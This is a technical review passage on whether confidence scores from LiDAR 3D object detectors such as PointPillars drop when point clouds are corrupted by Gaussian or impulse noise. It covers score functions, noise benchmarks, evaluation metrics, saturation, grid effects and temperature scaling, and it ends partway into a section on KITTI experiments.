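# Classifier confidence as a signal of corrupted LiDAR input in 3D object detectors, and the alternatives

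## How a LiDAR detector scores its boxes, and what counts as corrupted input

A LiDAR (light detection and ranging) sensor measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections. A scanning LiDAR on the roof of a car does this in many directions and produces a point cloud, which is a list of positions in space, each with a value for how strongly the surface reflected the light. A 3D object detector is a neural network that takes a point cloud and returns boxes around the cars, pedestrians and cyclists in it, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1.

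A LiDAR detector already gives every detection a score. If a fault or bad weather corrupts the points, these scores may fall, and the vehicle could treat the fall as a warning that its sensor data are bad. How well this can work depends a good deal on what the score measures, which varies between detectors even when they all call it "confidence".

### From points to scored boxes

A detector takes in a frame, which is one LiDAR sweep or a few sweeps merged, and outputs a set of boxes. *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) represents each box with nine entries: three for the centre, three for the size, one for the heading, one for the class and one for the confidence score. An alarm built on confidence uses only the last entry.

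PointPillars is a good example because it is simple and many later experiments use it. Lang, Vora and colleagues (2018) built it for KITTI, a public driving dataset. The network divides the ground into squares 0.16 m wide and treats the space above each square as one cell, called a "pillar". For cars, the grid reaches 70.4 m ahead and 40 m to either side, which makes 220,000 pillars. Only 6,000 to 9,000 of them contain any points. If a pillar holds more than 100 points, the software keeps 100 of them at random.

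Each point enters the network as nine numbers: its position, its reflectance, its offset from the average of the points in the pillar, and its offset from the pillar's centre. A small network layer turns these into 64 features. For each feature, the detector keeps only the largest value in the pillar, so a pillar with eighty points and a pillar with two both become a list of 64 numbers. The detector puts each list back in its pillar's place on the ground grid, forming a "pseudo-image" with 64 channels, compared with a photograph's three. The rest of the detector is an ordinary image network.

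That image network places template boxes, called anchors, at regular positions over the grid. The car anchor measures 1.6 by 3.9 by 1.5 m and comes in two orientations, giving roughly 110,000 candidate cars per frame. For each candidate, the network predicts a correction to the box and a logit, an unbounded number that another function converts into a confidence score. Several neighbouring anchors usually produce boxes for the same car, so the detector keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes any other whose intersection over union (IoU) with it exceeds 0.5. IoU is the area or volume that two boxes share divided by the total they cover together. The detector then drops boxes below a score cut-off, often 0.1.

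All of this took Lang and colleagues 16.2 ms per frame on a desktop computer. A LiDAR running at 20 Hz produces a sweep every 50 ms, which leaves time for a quick extra check but not for running four such networks one after another.

Other detectors represent the point cloud differently. *VoxelNet* (2017) divides space into blocks (voxels) of 0.2 by 0.2 by 0.4 m. Some networks read the raw points, and others project them onto a flat view from above or from the sensor. *A Survey on Deep-Learning-Based LiDAR 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Alaba and Ball, 2022) notes that projection and voxels both lose information, while using raw points keeps it but requires more computation. This loss matters for an alarm because a detector may discard some of the evidence of corruption before it computes any score.

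### Softmax, sigmoid and blended scores

Two functions turn logits into scores. If a candidate box has logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ classes, the softmax score of class $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

and the sigmoid score is

$$\sigma(z_k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_k}}.$$

Softmax scores always add up to 1, whereas sigmoid scores can all be close to zero. For example, if a candidate box on an empty stretch of road has logits of −4 for car, −5 for pedestrian and −6 for cyclist, the sigmoid scores are 0.018, 0.007 and 0.002. A softmax over the same logits gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which would put a fairly confident car on an empty road. A softmax detector therefore needs an extra "background" class for boxes that contain no object.

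Corruption can also affect sigmoid and softmax scores differently. If noise lowers all the logits by the same amount, every sigmoid score falls, but the softmax scores don't change because they depend only on the differences between logits. With just two classes, object and background, a softmax equals a sigmoid of the difference between the two logits, so it hardly matters which name is used.

In practice, PointPillars computes its class scores with a sigmoid, not the softmax that papers on uncertainty often assume every detector uses. Lang and colleagues trained these scores with the focal loss, $-\alpha(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the right answer. With their setting of $\gamma = 2$, a candidate that the network already gets right with probability 0.9 counts for a hundredth of its normal weight, which keeps the many easy background candidates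 from dominating training. They took their loss functions from *SECOND* (Yan, Mao and Li, 2018), an earlier voxel detector. The formula does not specify which function produces $p$, but the example in *Learn about Configs*, part of the documentation for the widely used toolbox MMDetection3D, switches the sigmoid on for this loss. So does a public PointPillars configuration file, *kitti point pillars mghead syncbn*, which uses a softmax only for the side task of telling the front of a car from its back.

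The two-stage detector in *Leveraging Heteroscedastic Aleatoric Uncertainties for Robust Real-Time LiDAR 3D Object Detection* (2018) outputs real softmax scores. *VoxelNet* also calls its anchor scores "softmax", though it trains them with binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for a yes-or-no decision.

Many newer detectors mix something else into the score. CenterPoint, the detector of *Center-based 3D Object Detection and Tracking* (2020), has no anchors. It draws one heatmap per class over the ground, and the height of a peak is the score of the object there. In its two-stage version, a second network predicts how well the box fits. The training target for that prediction is

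$$I = \min(1, \max(0,\; 2 \times \mathrm{IoU} - 0.5)),$$

which is 0 for an overlap of 0.25 or less with the true box and 1 for 0.75 or more. The final confidence is the geometric mean of the two numbers, so a heatmap peak of 0.9 and a fit of 0.4 give 0.6. The configuration file *pv rcnn*, for a two-stage detector of that name, sets the same limits of 0.25 and 0.75. *CenterFormer* (2022) multiplies the class score by a power of the predicted overlap.

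A fall in such a score may reflect lower confidence that the object is a car, or greater uncertainty about where the car's rear end is. Neither part of the score measures the condition of the points themselves. *GACE* (2023) attributes this to 3D detectors adopting their confidence estimates from image detectors and leaving geometric cues in the point cloud largely unused.

### Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise and the benchmarks

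Both kinds of noise come from image processing. Gaussian noise adds a small random number, drawn from a normal distribution, to the brightness of every pixel. Salt-and-pepper noise turns a small share of pixels fully white or fully black.

The definitions apply fairly well to a range image, which stores a LiDAR sweep as a grid with one row per laser, one column per horizontal angle and a distance in each cell. Gaussian noise shifts every distance a little, and salt-and-pepper noise sets a few cells to zero or the maximum range.

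The image definition of salt-and-pepper noise doesn't apply to point clouds, because nothing in a list of coordinates corresponds to black or white. For a point cloud, the term can mean deleting points, scattering them far away, adding false ones or shifting a few by a fixed distance, which are quite different kinds of damage. The main benchmarks avoid the term and mostly use "impulse noise".

The three most relevant of these benchmarks define different sets of corruptions. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) defines 27 for LiDAR and cameras, each with five severities. Li and colleagues define 25 for LiDAR, also with five severities each. *Robo3D* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) defines eight, each with three severities. None of the eight has "Gaussian" or "impulse" in its name, but two are nearly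 equivalent to corruptions that do.

| Benchmark and name | What happens to the points | Severity steps | Fault it stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, Gaussian noise | Random shift of every point's coordinates | 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10 m | Inaccurate ranging |
| Dong and colleagues, impulse noise | Impulse error in some points | 3.3, 4, 5, 6.7, 10% of points | Inaccurate ranging |
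| Dong and colleagues, crosstalk | Gaussian shift of 3 m in a few points | 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6, 2% of points | Several LiDARs at close range |
| Li and colleagues, Gaussian noise | Random shift of every point's distance from the sensor | 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12 m | Strong light, poor ranging, vibration |
| Li and colleagues, impulse noise | Fixed shift of 0.2 m, nearer or farther, in some points | 3.3, 4, 5, 6.7, 10% of points | Strong light, poor ranging, vibration |
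| Kong and colleagues, motion blur (KITTI) | Random shift of every point's coordinates | 0.04, 0.08, 0.10 m | Vehicle movement, bumpy roads |
| Kong and colleagues, crosstalk (KITTI) | Large Gaussian shift in a few points | 0.6, 0.8, 1% of points | Other vehicles' LiDARs |

The same operation, a Gaussian shift of every coordinate, represents a ranging error in one benchmark and a bumpy road in another. The severity steps aren't comparable across benchmarks either. Li and colleagues move each point along its laser beam, which is how a pure ranging error behaves. Dong and colleagues shift the coordinates, so points also move sideways off the beam. If the three coordinates shift independently with a standard deviation of 0.10 m, the typical displacement is about 0.17 m, which makes Dong and colleagues' top step harsher than Li and colleagues', despite the smaller number. Even within one benchmark,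 the same corruption can differ greatly in size between datasets. The heaviest motion blur in Kong and colleagues' benchmark is 0.10 m on KITTI and 0.40 m on nuScenes, another driving dataset with a sparser LiDAR.

Li et al. and Dong et al. also include object-level versions of their corruptions, which disturb only the points inside the labelled boxes to imitate dark or rough surfaces. Generating them requires the labels. They leave the road and buildings clean, so a check on the whole cloud has much less corruption to detect.

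According to *Robust 3D Object Detection using Probabilistic Point Clouds from Single-Photon LiDARs* (2025), the "clean" point clouds in widely used datasets have already been processed to remove low-confidence returns. Researchers who add synthetic noise to these datasets therefore add it after the stage that might have filtered some of it out. The results show how the detector responds to noise, but are only indirect evidence of how a whole vehicle would respond.

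### Wrong boxes, missed objects and corrupted frames

People who want a warning from confidence scores may want any of three different warnings.

The most modest use of confidence is to warn that a particular box is wrong. To test this, researchers need labelled objects and a rule for what counts as a correct box. On KITTI, the usual rule is an IoU of at least 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists. Researchers can then mark each box as right or wrong and check whether the wrong ones score lower.

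A warning about a missed object is harder to get, because an overlooked pedestrian has no box and so no score. The labels must cover every object in the scene, and the signal has to come from somewhere other than the final list of boxes. Filters make the gap wider. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), for instance, four PointPillars networks vote on cars. Each network keeps its boxes with a score of at least 0.1, and a detection survives only if at least three of the four contribute an overlapping box. A car that two networks found leaves no trace in the output. (Readers of Li and colleagues should also know that their "missed detection" means a predicted box that touches no labelled object. Most people would call that a false alarm.)

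A warning that the input is corrupted requires frames known to be clean and frames known to be corrupted, but no object labels. Telling the two apart is trivial when the noise is injected, but with recordings from the road, someone has to decide at what point a wet sensor cover counts as corruption.

A detector can produce mostly correct boxes from a corrupted frame and still make mistakes on a clean one, such as missing a half-hidden cyclist. Averaged over eight detectors, Li and colleagues' impulse noise lowered average precision on cars (a combined measure of objects found and boxes correct) by about 2.5 points, while their Gaussian noise lowered it by about 9.7. Most boxes in a frame with impulse noise may therefore be correct. High scores on those boxes are appropriate, but they don't reveal that the input is corrupted.

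Corruption is a property of a frame, but scores belong to boxes, so the scores also have to be pooled into one value per frame. The mean, the obvious choice, can rise even when noise lowers every score. Suppose a clean frame has five boxes scoring 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.58. Noise lowers the scores to 0.85, 0.75, 0.6, 0.08 and 0.05. The last two boxes now fall below the cut-off of 0.1 and are discarded, and the mean of the remaining three is 0.73. Counting boxes would catch this case, but the count also drops when the car turns into a quiet street. The mean is also undefined for a frame with no boxes.

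The scores also depend on the scene. A distant car returns fewer reflections than a near one, so a clean frame full of distant traffic can have a lower mean score than a corrupted frame with three cars close to the sensor. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) avoids this problem by running seven detectors on a clean frame and a corrupted copy of it. It then adds up the absolute changes in the scores of matching boxes, the changes in their positions, and half the penalty for boxes without a match. This is a sensible way to measure how sensitive a frame is to corruption, and the method uses it to order training frames. It can't detect corruption on the road, because the vehicle has no clean copy to compare with.

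### How to grade a warning signal

The usual measure of how well a signal separates bad cases from good ones is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the signal ranks a random bad case above a random good one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, five clean frames might have mean scores of 0.82, 0.78, 0.74, 0.70 and 0.58, and five corrupted frames 0.76, 0.72, 0.66, 0.60 and 0.52. A lower mean should indicate corruption. The corrupted frame has the lower mean in 18 of the 25 possible pairs of one clean and one corrupted frame, so the AUROC is 18/25, or 0.72.

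However, a vehicle needs a threshold to act on, not just a ranking. We can judge a threshold by its false-alarm rate at a fixed recall. Catching four of the five corrupted frames (80% recall) requires an alarm at scores of 0.72 and below, which also flags two of the five clean frames, a false-alarm rate of 40%. Catching all five raises the false-alarm rate to 60%.

Even with much better figures, most alarms can be false, because most frames on the road are clean. Suppose one frame in a thousand is corrupted, and an alarm catches 95% of those with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Out of 100,000 frames, it flags 95 corrupted ones and 4,995 clean ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. The AUROC doesn't reflect this because it doesn't depend on how rare corruption is. Requiring several alarms in a row helps if the false ones are scattered at random, but helps much less if an unusual street causes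 many in a row.

Calibration is a separate matter. A detector is well calibrated if, among its boxes with a score near 0.8, about 80% are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the boxes into $B$ bins by score and averages the gap:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|,$$

where $n_b$ of the $N$ boxes fall into bin $b$, $\mathrm{acc}_b$ is the share of them that are correct and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ is their mean score. If 60 boxes average 0.9 and 48 are correct, while 40 boxes average 0.4 and 18 are correct, the gaps are 0.10 and 0.05 and the ECE is 0.08.

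A low ECE does not show that a detector's scores separate its correct boxes from its wrong ones. A detector that gave every box a score of 0.7, and was right 70% of the time, would have an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5 for finding its own wrong boxes. ECE also leaves out missed objects, since they have no score. For detectors with blended scores, part of the calibration error comes from the design of the training target. In the second stage of CenterPoint, a car box with an IoU of 0.6 gets a target of 0.7, but the KITTI rule for cars counts that box as wrong. Even a second stage that predicted its target perfectly would therefore give a score of 0.7 to every such box.

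## Why the confidence score can stay high when the points are wrong

Noise can shift every point in a frame and barely change a detector's scores. Two possible reasons are arithmetic, a third rests partly on a theorem about neural networks, and a fourth is a guess about the grid that fits some experiments but not others. The unchanged scores may also be correct, because the boxes are still good.

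### Saturation

The sigmoid is nearly flat at both ends. A logit that falls from 6 to 4 lowers the score only from 0.998 to 0.982, while an equal fall from 1 to −1 lowers it from 0.73 to 0.27. The slope of the curve at score $p$ is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 and about 0.002 at 0.998. The logit for a clearly visible car can therefore fall a long way before the score changes noticeably. A softmax also flattens as the gap between its logits grows.

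That follows from the formula alone, but the formula doesn't determine how many real boxes score that high. There is some reason to expect fewer in PointPillars than in an ordinary classifier. Raising a correct candidate's logit from 4 to 6 reduces the usual cross-entropy loss by about 0.016. With the focal loss that Lang and colleagues used, the reduction is about 0.000006 (leaving out the constant $\alpha$), so pushing scores that high barely reduces the training loss.

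Saturation does not change the ranking of single boxes. The sigmoid always rises with the logit, so sorting boxes by score or by logit gives the same order and the same AUROC. But saturation can mislead an alarm that averages the scores. Suppose a clean frame has two boxes with logits of 6 and 0, and noise changes these to 4 and 0.2. The mean logit falls from 3 to 2.1, but the mean score rises from 0.749 to 0.766, because the large fall happens where the sigmoid is flat and the small rise where it is steep. Averaging the logits instead of the scores avoids this problem.

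### Training only on clean data

Detectors mostly learn from hard labels, with a target of 1 for a candidate box that matches an object and 0 for background. For a matched candidate, the cross-entropy loss is $-\log\sigma(z)$, which keeps shrinking as the logit $z$ grows and never reaches zero. If all the training frames are clean, the loss doesn't depend on the scores for corrupted frames, so training does nothing to make those scores low, although they may turn out that way.

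The strongest theoretical result here comes from Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU network is one whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, and most detectors contain many such units. A network of this kind cuts the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing factor $\alpha$. Because there are finitely many regions and each is convex, the input eventually enters one region and never leaves. From then on, the gap between the logits of two classes is

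$$f_k(\alpha x) - f_j(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j),$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are the slope and the constant for class $k$ in that region. The gap grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so the softmax score of the leading class tends to 1. The only condition is that no two classes have identical slopes, which a trained network will almost always satisfy. The proof holds for almost every starting input.

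Hein and colleagues' theorem proves overconfidence only as inputs move without limit away from the training data. They point out that it does not directly cover images, because pixel values have a maximum. It does not cover LiDAR noise either, because the PointPillars grid ends at 70.4 m and a point that moves by 10 cm is still close to its original position.

*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) defines confidence in the two-class case as $\sigma(|f|)$, which is high whenever the logit $f$ is far from zero in either direction. In a detector with sigmoid scores, a very negative logit means a confident prediction of background, so extreme inputs could produce missed objects as easily as high-scoring boxes.

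Hein and colleagues also measured the confidence of image classifiers on noise. They shuffled the pixels of training images or drew pixels at random, then smoothed the result. The table gives the mean top-class score for networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). The AUROC measures how well that score separates real images from noise.

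| Training images | Confidence on real test images | Confidence on noise | AUROC | Confidence on noise after training with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.991 | 0.463 | 0.998 | 0.100 |
| SVHN | 0.980 | 0.720 | 0.943 | 0.100 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.825 | 0.827 | 0.100 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.751 | 0.614 | 0.672 | 0.010 |

Confidence fell on noise in all four cases, but the CIFAR-10 network still gave pure noise an average score of 0.825. A threshold that accepted 95% of real photographs also accepted 82% of the noise images.

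The last column is the best evidence that clean training data are part of the cause. For those networks, half of every training batch was noise images, with equal probabilities for all classes as the target. Confidence on new noise images dropped to the lowest possible value, 0.1 for ten classes and 0.01 for a hundred. Test error on CIFAR-10 stayed at 8.87%. However, this training barely changed confidence on other unfamiliar inputs. On photographs from CIFAR-100, the CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence only fell from 0.764 to 0.761. If LiDAR detectors behave similarly, adding one type of noise to the training set may do little to lower confidence on other types.

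Papers on LiDAR detectors often present the problem as established. Feng, Rosenbaum and Dietmayer (2018), in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, warn that a single prediction can understate the uncertainty of samples unlike the training data. *Deep Active Learning for Efficient Training of a LiDAR 3D Object Detector* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about softmax scores on unseen data. Pitropov, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *LiDAR-MIMO*, call detector scores inaccurate estimates of the probability of error. All three base these claims on general work on neural networks, so their agreement is little independent evidence about corrupted point clouds.

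Kristiadi and colleagues proved that a fairly cheap change puts a ceiling on far-away confidence in the two-class case. The change treats the network's weights as uncertain, with a normal distribution around their trained values, which gives each logit $f$ a variance $v$. The score becomes approximately

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{f}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right).$$

With a logit of 6 and a variance of 20, the score is 0.88, compared with 0.998 from the plain sigmoid. If the input moves ten times as far out, the logit grows to about 60 and the variance to about 2,000, but the score is still only 0.89. Treating only the last layer's weights as uncertain is enough to cap the score in this way. However, the guarantee again applies to inputs far from the training data, and it does not imply that 5 cm of noise would lower a score.

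### What the grid absorbs

Many detectors sort points into cells before the network sees them, so a small shift may leave a point in the same cell. How often this happens is easy to estimate. Take a cell of width $w$ and a point at a uniformly random position in it. A shift of size $|\varepsilon|$ along one axis leaves the point inside with probability $1 - |\varepsilon|/w$, or zero if the shift is larger than the cell. Averaging over normally distributed shifts with standard deviation $s$ gives

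$$P_{\text{stay}} = \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{w}{s\sqrt{2}}\right) - \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{s}{w}\left(1 - e^{-w^2/(2s^2)}\right),$$

where the first term is the probability that the shift is smaller than the cell. For $w = 0.16$ m and $s = 0.02$ m this is 0.90. A pillar has two horizontal axes, and if the shifts along them are independent, the point stays with probability $0.90^2$, or 0.81. About 19% of points therefore move to another pillar. The same calculation for the five steps of Dong and colleagues' Gaussian noise gives these shares:

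| Standard deviation per axis | Points that leave a 0.16 m pillar | Points that leave a 0.10 m cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 m | 19% | 29% |
| 0.04 m | 36% | 53% |
| 0.06 m | 51% | 70% |
| 0.08 m | 63% | 80% |
| 0.10 m | 72% | 86% |

Noise along the laser beam, as in Li and colleagues' benchmark, moves fewer points out of their pillars. When the beam points straight ahead, the noise shifts points along only one axis, and 10 cm of noise moves 47% of them out of their pillars.

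At 2 cm, most points stay in the same pillar, but at 10 cm most do not. A shift within a pillar still changes the input to PointPillars, because the network also receives each point's exact position and offsets. The network keeps only the largest value of each feature, which can hide some of this change. The 2018 detector of Feng, Rosenbaum and Dietmayer instead receives maps of height, intensity and density on a 0.1 m grid, and a sideways shift within a cell changes none of these. However, its cells are smaller than pillars, so more points leave them.

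A point that moves to another pillar doesn't necessarily cause a serious problem either. A shift of 10 cm usually puts the point in a neighbouring pillar, and the image network that follows combines neighbouring pillars.

It is unclear whether the grid protects detectors in this way. Li and colleagues suggested it as a "plausible explanation" for their finding that voxel detectors withstood most corruptions better than PointRCNN, which reads raw points. Their results for Gaussian range noise don't fit this explanation well. PointRCNN lost 10.0 points of average precision on cars, while five of the seven detectors that use voxels lost more, up to 13.0 points. The other two, both from the VoTr family, lost about 5 points. PointRCNN did come last under impulse noise, but the grid is an unlikely reason. Each affected point moves 0.2 m, which is more than the width of a PointPillars cell, so every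 affected point on a beam straight ahead would move to a different pillar. The losses seem more likely to be small because at least 90% of the points stay in place.

Tokuda, Shinkuma and colleagues (2022) provide better support in *Feature-based model selection for object detection from point cloud data*. They added Gaussian noise to KITTI frames and compared six detectors. PointPillars was the least accurate on cars with clean data, but the best in most cases at noise levels of 0.08 and above. At 0.10, its accuracy was 32 points higher than that of one voxel detector. Tokuda and colleagues say this is probably due to its coarser grid. The six networks differ in much besides cell size, so a fair test would vary the cell size in one detector. Both studies also measured accuracy rather than confidence scores, so it is an inference that a grid that absorbs noise also keeps confidence high.

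### Boxes that drop out of the average

The mean score includes only boxes above the cut-off, so it can understate the loss of confidence when weak boxes fall below it. Suppose a clean frame has ten boxes, six with a score of 0.9, two with 0.6 and two with 0.4, for a mean of 0.74. Noise lowers every score by 0.15, and the cut-off is 0.3. The two weakest boxes fall to 0.25 and no longer count. Of the remaining eight, six score 0.75 and two score 0.45, for a mean of 0.675. The mean has fallen by only 0.065. With a cut-off of 0.1, all ten boxes would have remained and the mean would have fallen by the full 0.15.

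Mean confidence can rise when the detector misses objects. If a frame has six cars detected at 0.9 and four pedestrians at 0.5, the mean is 0.74. If noise removes the pedestrian detections and leaves the cars unchanged, the mean rises to 0.9, so an alarm triggered by low mean confidence becomes less likely to go off even though the detector has lost four pedestrians.

This selection effect is also arithmetic. Its size depends on how many boxes score just above the cut-off, and the evidence on that is indirect. In all eight detectors that Li and colleagues tested, Gaussian range noise reduced the share of car boxes that touched no labelled object, by 4.0 percentage points on average. If these false alarms mostly have low scores, the noise removed boxes that had been lowering the mean. In a related test, Tokuda and colleagues thinned point clouds to a quarter of their points and compared versions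 of the same detector that differed only in their training data. The more accurate versions did not necessarily have higher mean or median scores, which they attributed to a mixture of confident detections, low-confidence ones and many missed objects. They compared models rather than clean and corrupted frames, but missing boxes distort both comparisons.

What researchers count as a missed object also depends on the cut-off. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026), a study of deliberate attacks, tried cut-offs from 0.10 to 0.25 and chose 0.15. If an attack lowers a box's score to 0.18, the box still counts as a detection at 0.15, though a weaker one, but the object counts as missed at 0.20. Studies with different cut-offs can therefore reach different conclusions about whether noise lowers confidence or removes objects, even when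 the networks behave identically.

An alarm could use the scores from before the cut-off, which would include the weakened boxes. But most of the roughly 110,000 candidate boxes in a PointPillars frame cover empty road, and their near-zero scores would dominate a simple average.

### When a steady score is correct

A confidence score that stays the same when noise is added is a fault only where accuracy falls. If the boxes with a score of 0.9 are right as often after the noise as before, a well-calibrated detector should still give them 0.9, and a lower score would make it underconfident.

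Corrupted points often hardly reduce a detector's accuracy. Li and colleagues found that Gaussian range noise of 4 cm lowered average precision for cars by 1.65 points, so confidence scores that barely moved would be about right. At 12 cm the drop was 19.74 points, and unchanged scores would be much harder to defend. Impulse noise lowered average precision by only 4.97 points, even with a tenth of the LiDAR points displaced.

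How far confidence should fall can also differ between classes in the same frame. In the four detectors that Li and colleagues tested on pedestrians, Gaussian range noise lowered pedestrian accuracy by 37 points, averaged over all severities, from a clean average of about 54. Car accuracy fell by 9.7 points. Pedestrians are small, so the same shift blurs a larger part of their shape. It might therefore be correct for car confidence scores to stay high while pedestrian scores fall sharply, but on a street full of parked cars the frame average would hide the difference.

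A large loss of average precision does not prove that the remaining scores are too high. A detector might output 20 boxes on a clean frame, 18 of them correct, and 10 boxes on the corrupted frame, 9 of them correct. A mean score of 0.9 would be calibrated on both frames, even though the detector found half as many cars on the corrupted one. Li and colleagues' data look somewhat like this. Under Gaussian range noise, the share of labelled cars that the detectors found fell by 12.4 percentage points. The share of wrong boxes in their output rose by only about 1.5 percentage points, if one adds up the three kinds of error in the study. A mean score that barely changed would therefore be nearly accurate for the output boxes, but it would not reflect the missing cars.

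The total is small because a drop in boxes on empty ground offset a 4.7-point rise in the share of boxes that touched a car but fitted it badly. A badly placed box around a real car can easily keep a high class score, so the mean could be about right even though some high-scoring boxes had become wrong.

Tokuda and colleagues also trained their detectors on noisy data. For test frames with noise of 0.08, the version trained at that noise level was the most accurate in 15 of 18 combinations of detector and object class. If such a detector finds the objects despite the noise, its scores should stay high. Making a detector more robust therefore makes its confidence a worse signal of corruption, although the score remains a good guide to which boxes are wrong.

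This defence of flat scores has limits. According to *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), earlier work found that classifiers become both less accurate and less well calibrated when the test data differ from the training data. Calibration would have held if the scores had fallen in step with accuracy, so at least in those classifiers, the scores did not change as they should have.

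### Rescaling the scores

Temperature scaling is a standard treatment for overconfident networks. It divides every logit by one positive number $T$ before the sigmoid or softmax. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found it the simplest of the methods it compared and often the most effective. The usual way to choose $T$ is to minimise the cross-entropy loss on labelled data kept out of training, as Mattei and Loureiro (2026) explain in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*.

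Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 lowers the scores for logits of 6 and 4 from 0.998 and 0.982 to 0.953 and 0.881, which makes the drop between them easier to see. But dividing by a positive temperature never changes which logit is larger. Suppose a wrong box in a noisy frame has a logit of 5 and a correct box has a logit of 3, giving sigmoid scores of 0.993 and 0.953. With $T = 2$ the scores become 0.924 and 0.818, and with $T = 5$ they become 0.731 and 0.646. The wrong box scores higher at every temperature, so the AUROC for finding wrong boxes stays the same however much the calibration error improves.

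Temperature can change the order of scores in two cases. The first is when scores are averaged over a frame, because temperature changes the curve before the averaging. In the two-box example of saturation, $T = 2$ gives a mean of 0.726 for the clean frame and 0.703 for the corrupted one, so the clean frame correctly scores higher. Temperature can thus undo some of the damage from saturation, as averaging the logits does. The second case is a softmax over three or more classes. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling preserves the order of the classes within one prediction, but it can still change which of two boxes has the higher top score. With logits of (4, 0, 0) and (3, 0, −20), the top scores are 0.965 and 0.953. At $T = 2$ they are 0.787 and 0.818. A temperature fitted to clean data contains no information about noise, so there is no reason for these swaps to favour the correct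 box.

Rescaling also changes which boxes pass the cut-off. If an engineer sets $T = 2$ and leaves the cut-off at 0.1, boxes with an original score as low as 0.012 pass, so the engineer also has to adjust the cut-off.

Hein and colleagues note that temperature scaling cannot prevent high confidence on inputs far from the training data. The gap between the logits grows without limit as inputs move away from that data, so dividing it by a constant only makes confidence rise more slowly. Kristiadi and colleagues found that a network trained on a small artificial dataset was still overconfident far from its data after temperature scaling.

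A temperature that varies with the input could change the order of the boxes. Mattei and Loureiro mention methods in which a neural network chooses the temperature for each input. To lower the scores on a corrupted frame, such a network would first have to detect some sign of the corruption, and an alarm could use that sign directly.

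## Noise-injection experiments on the confidence score

Researchers could easily test directly whether softmax confidence barely changes under Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise by running a detector on clean frames and noisy copies, then comparing the mean scores and the accuracy. The closest published experiments measure slightly different things, such as how well the scores separate correct boxes from wrong ones, or how often a classifier gives no answer. They show that noise can leave wrong boxes with higher scores than correct ones, but not that the mean score barely changes.

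*Image-Guided Outdoor LiDAR Perception Quality Assessment for Autonomous Driving* (2024) warns that people often misread detector scores as a measure of point-cloud quality. Even if a score doesn't measure that quality, it could still fall whenever the quality is poor, and only an experiment can show whether it does.

### Softmax scores on unusual point clouds

*When Does Score Fusion Help?* (Szabó, Weltsch and Ádámné-Major, 2026) is the nearest test of softmax confidence as an alarm. It compares how well several scores separate 15,527 unusual LiDAR frames from 241,346 normal ones in nuScenes. The highest softmax probability was the best single score, with an AUROC of 0.816, which means it was lower for the unusual frame in about 82% of pairs of one unusual and one normal frame. Combining it with a second score raised the AUROC only to 0.828, and calibrating the scores on separate data removed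 even this gain.

Softmax confidence therefore has some use on LiDAR data. However, Szabó and colleagues also separately tested degraded sensor data, and there the useful signal came from a score based on the network's internal features. A score that works well for detecting unfamiliar scenes won't necessarily work well for detecting a failing sensor.

In *Beyond Confidence*, Kumar, Darabi and colleagues (2025) let a classifier abstain when its softmax probability was too low. They tested it on two sets of photographs and on ModelNet40, a collection of single-object point clouds. As they made simulated rain, fog, snow and motion blur more severe, the abstention rate rose from 13.5% to 63.4%. If the threshold stayed fixed, the softmax scores must have changed a good deal.

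Kumar and colleagues report an AUROC of about 0.995, which is harder to interpret. They chose the abstention threshold using the probability that the network gave to the true class. The true class is unknown on a vehicle, and they don't specify which class replaces it in their formula for new inputs. A low probability for the true class also almost defines a wrong answer, so this probability would separate right answers from wrong ones very well on any dataset.

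Alonso, Li and Li (2025) built the *ModelNet40-E* benchmark by adding synthetic LiDAR-like noise to the ModelNet40 objects and recording the mean and standard deviation of the Gaussian noise at each point. Researchers can therefore compare a classifier's uncertainty with the known quality of the measurements. But a classifier receives one object and labels it. It can't miss an object or detect one that isn't there, so good calibration on this benchmark would reveal little about a detector's missed objects and false boxes.

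### Noise and false points on KITTI

The most detailed experiment with LiDAR detectors is in *Bounded Graph Conditioning for LiDAR 3D Object Detection Under Sensor Degradation* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026; a different group from Li, Wang and colleagues, who made the 2022 corruption benchmark). Li, Sun and colleagues trained PointPillars, SECOND and Voxel R-CNN (a two-stage voxel detector) on clean KITTI frames and corrupted only the test frames.

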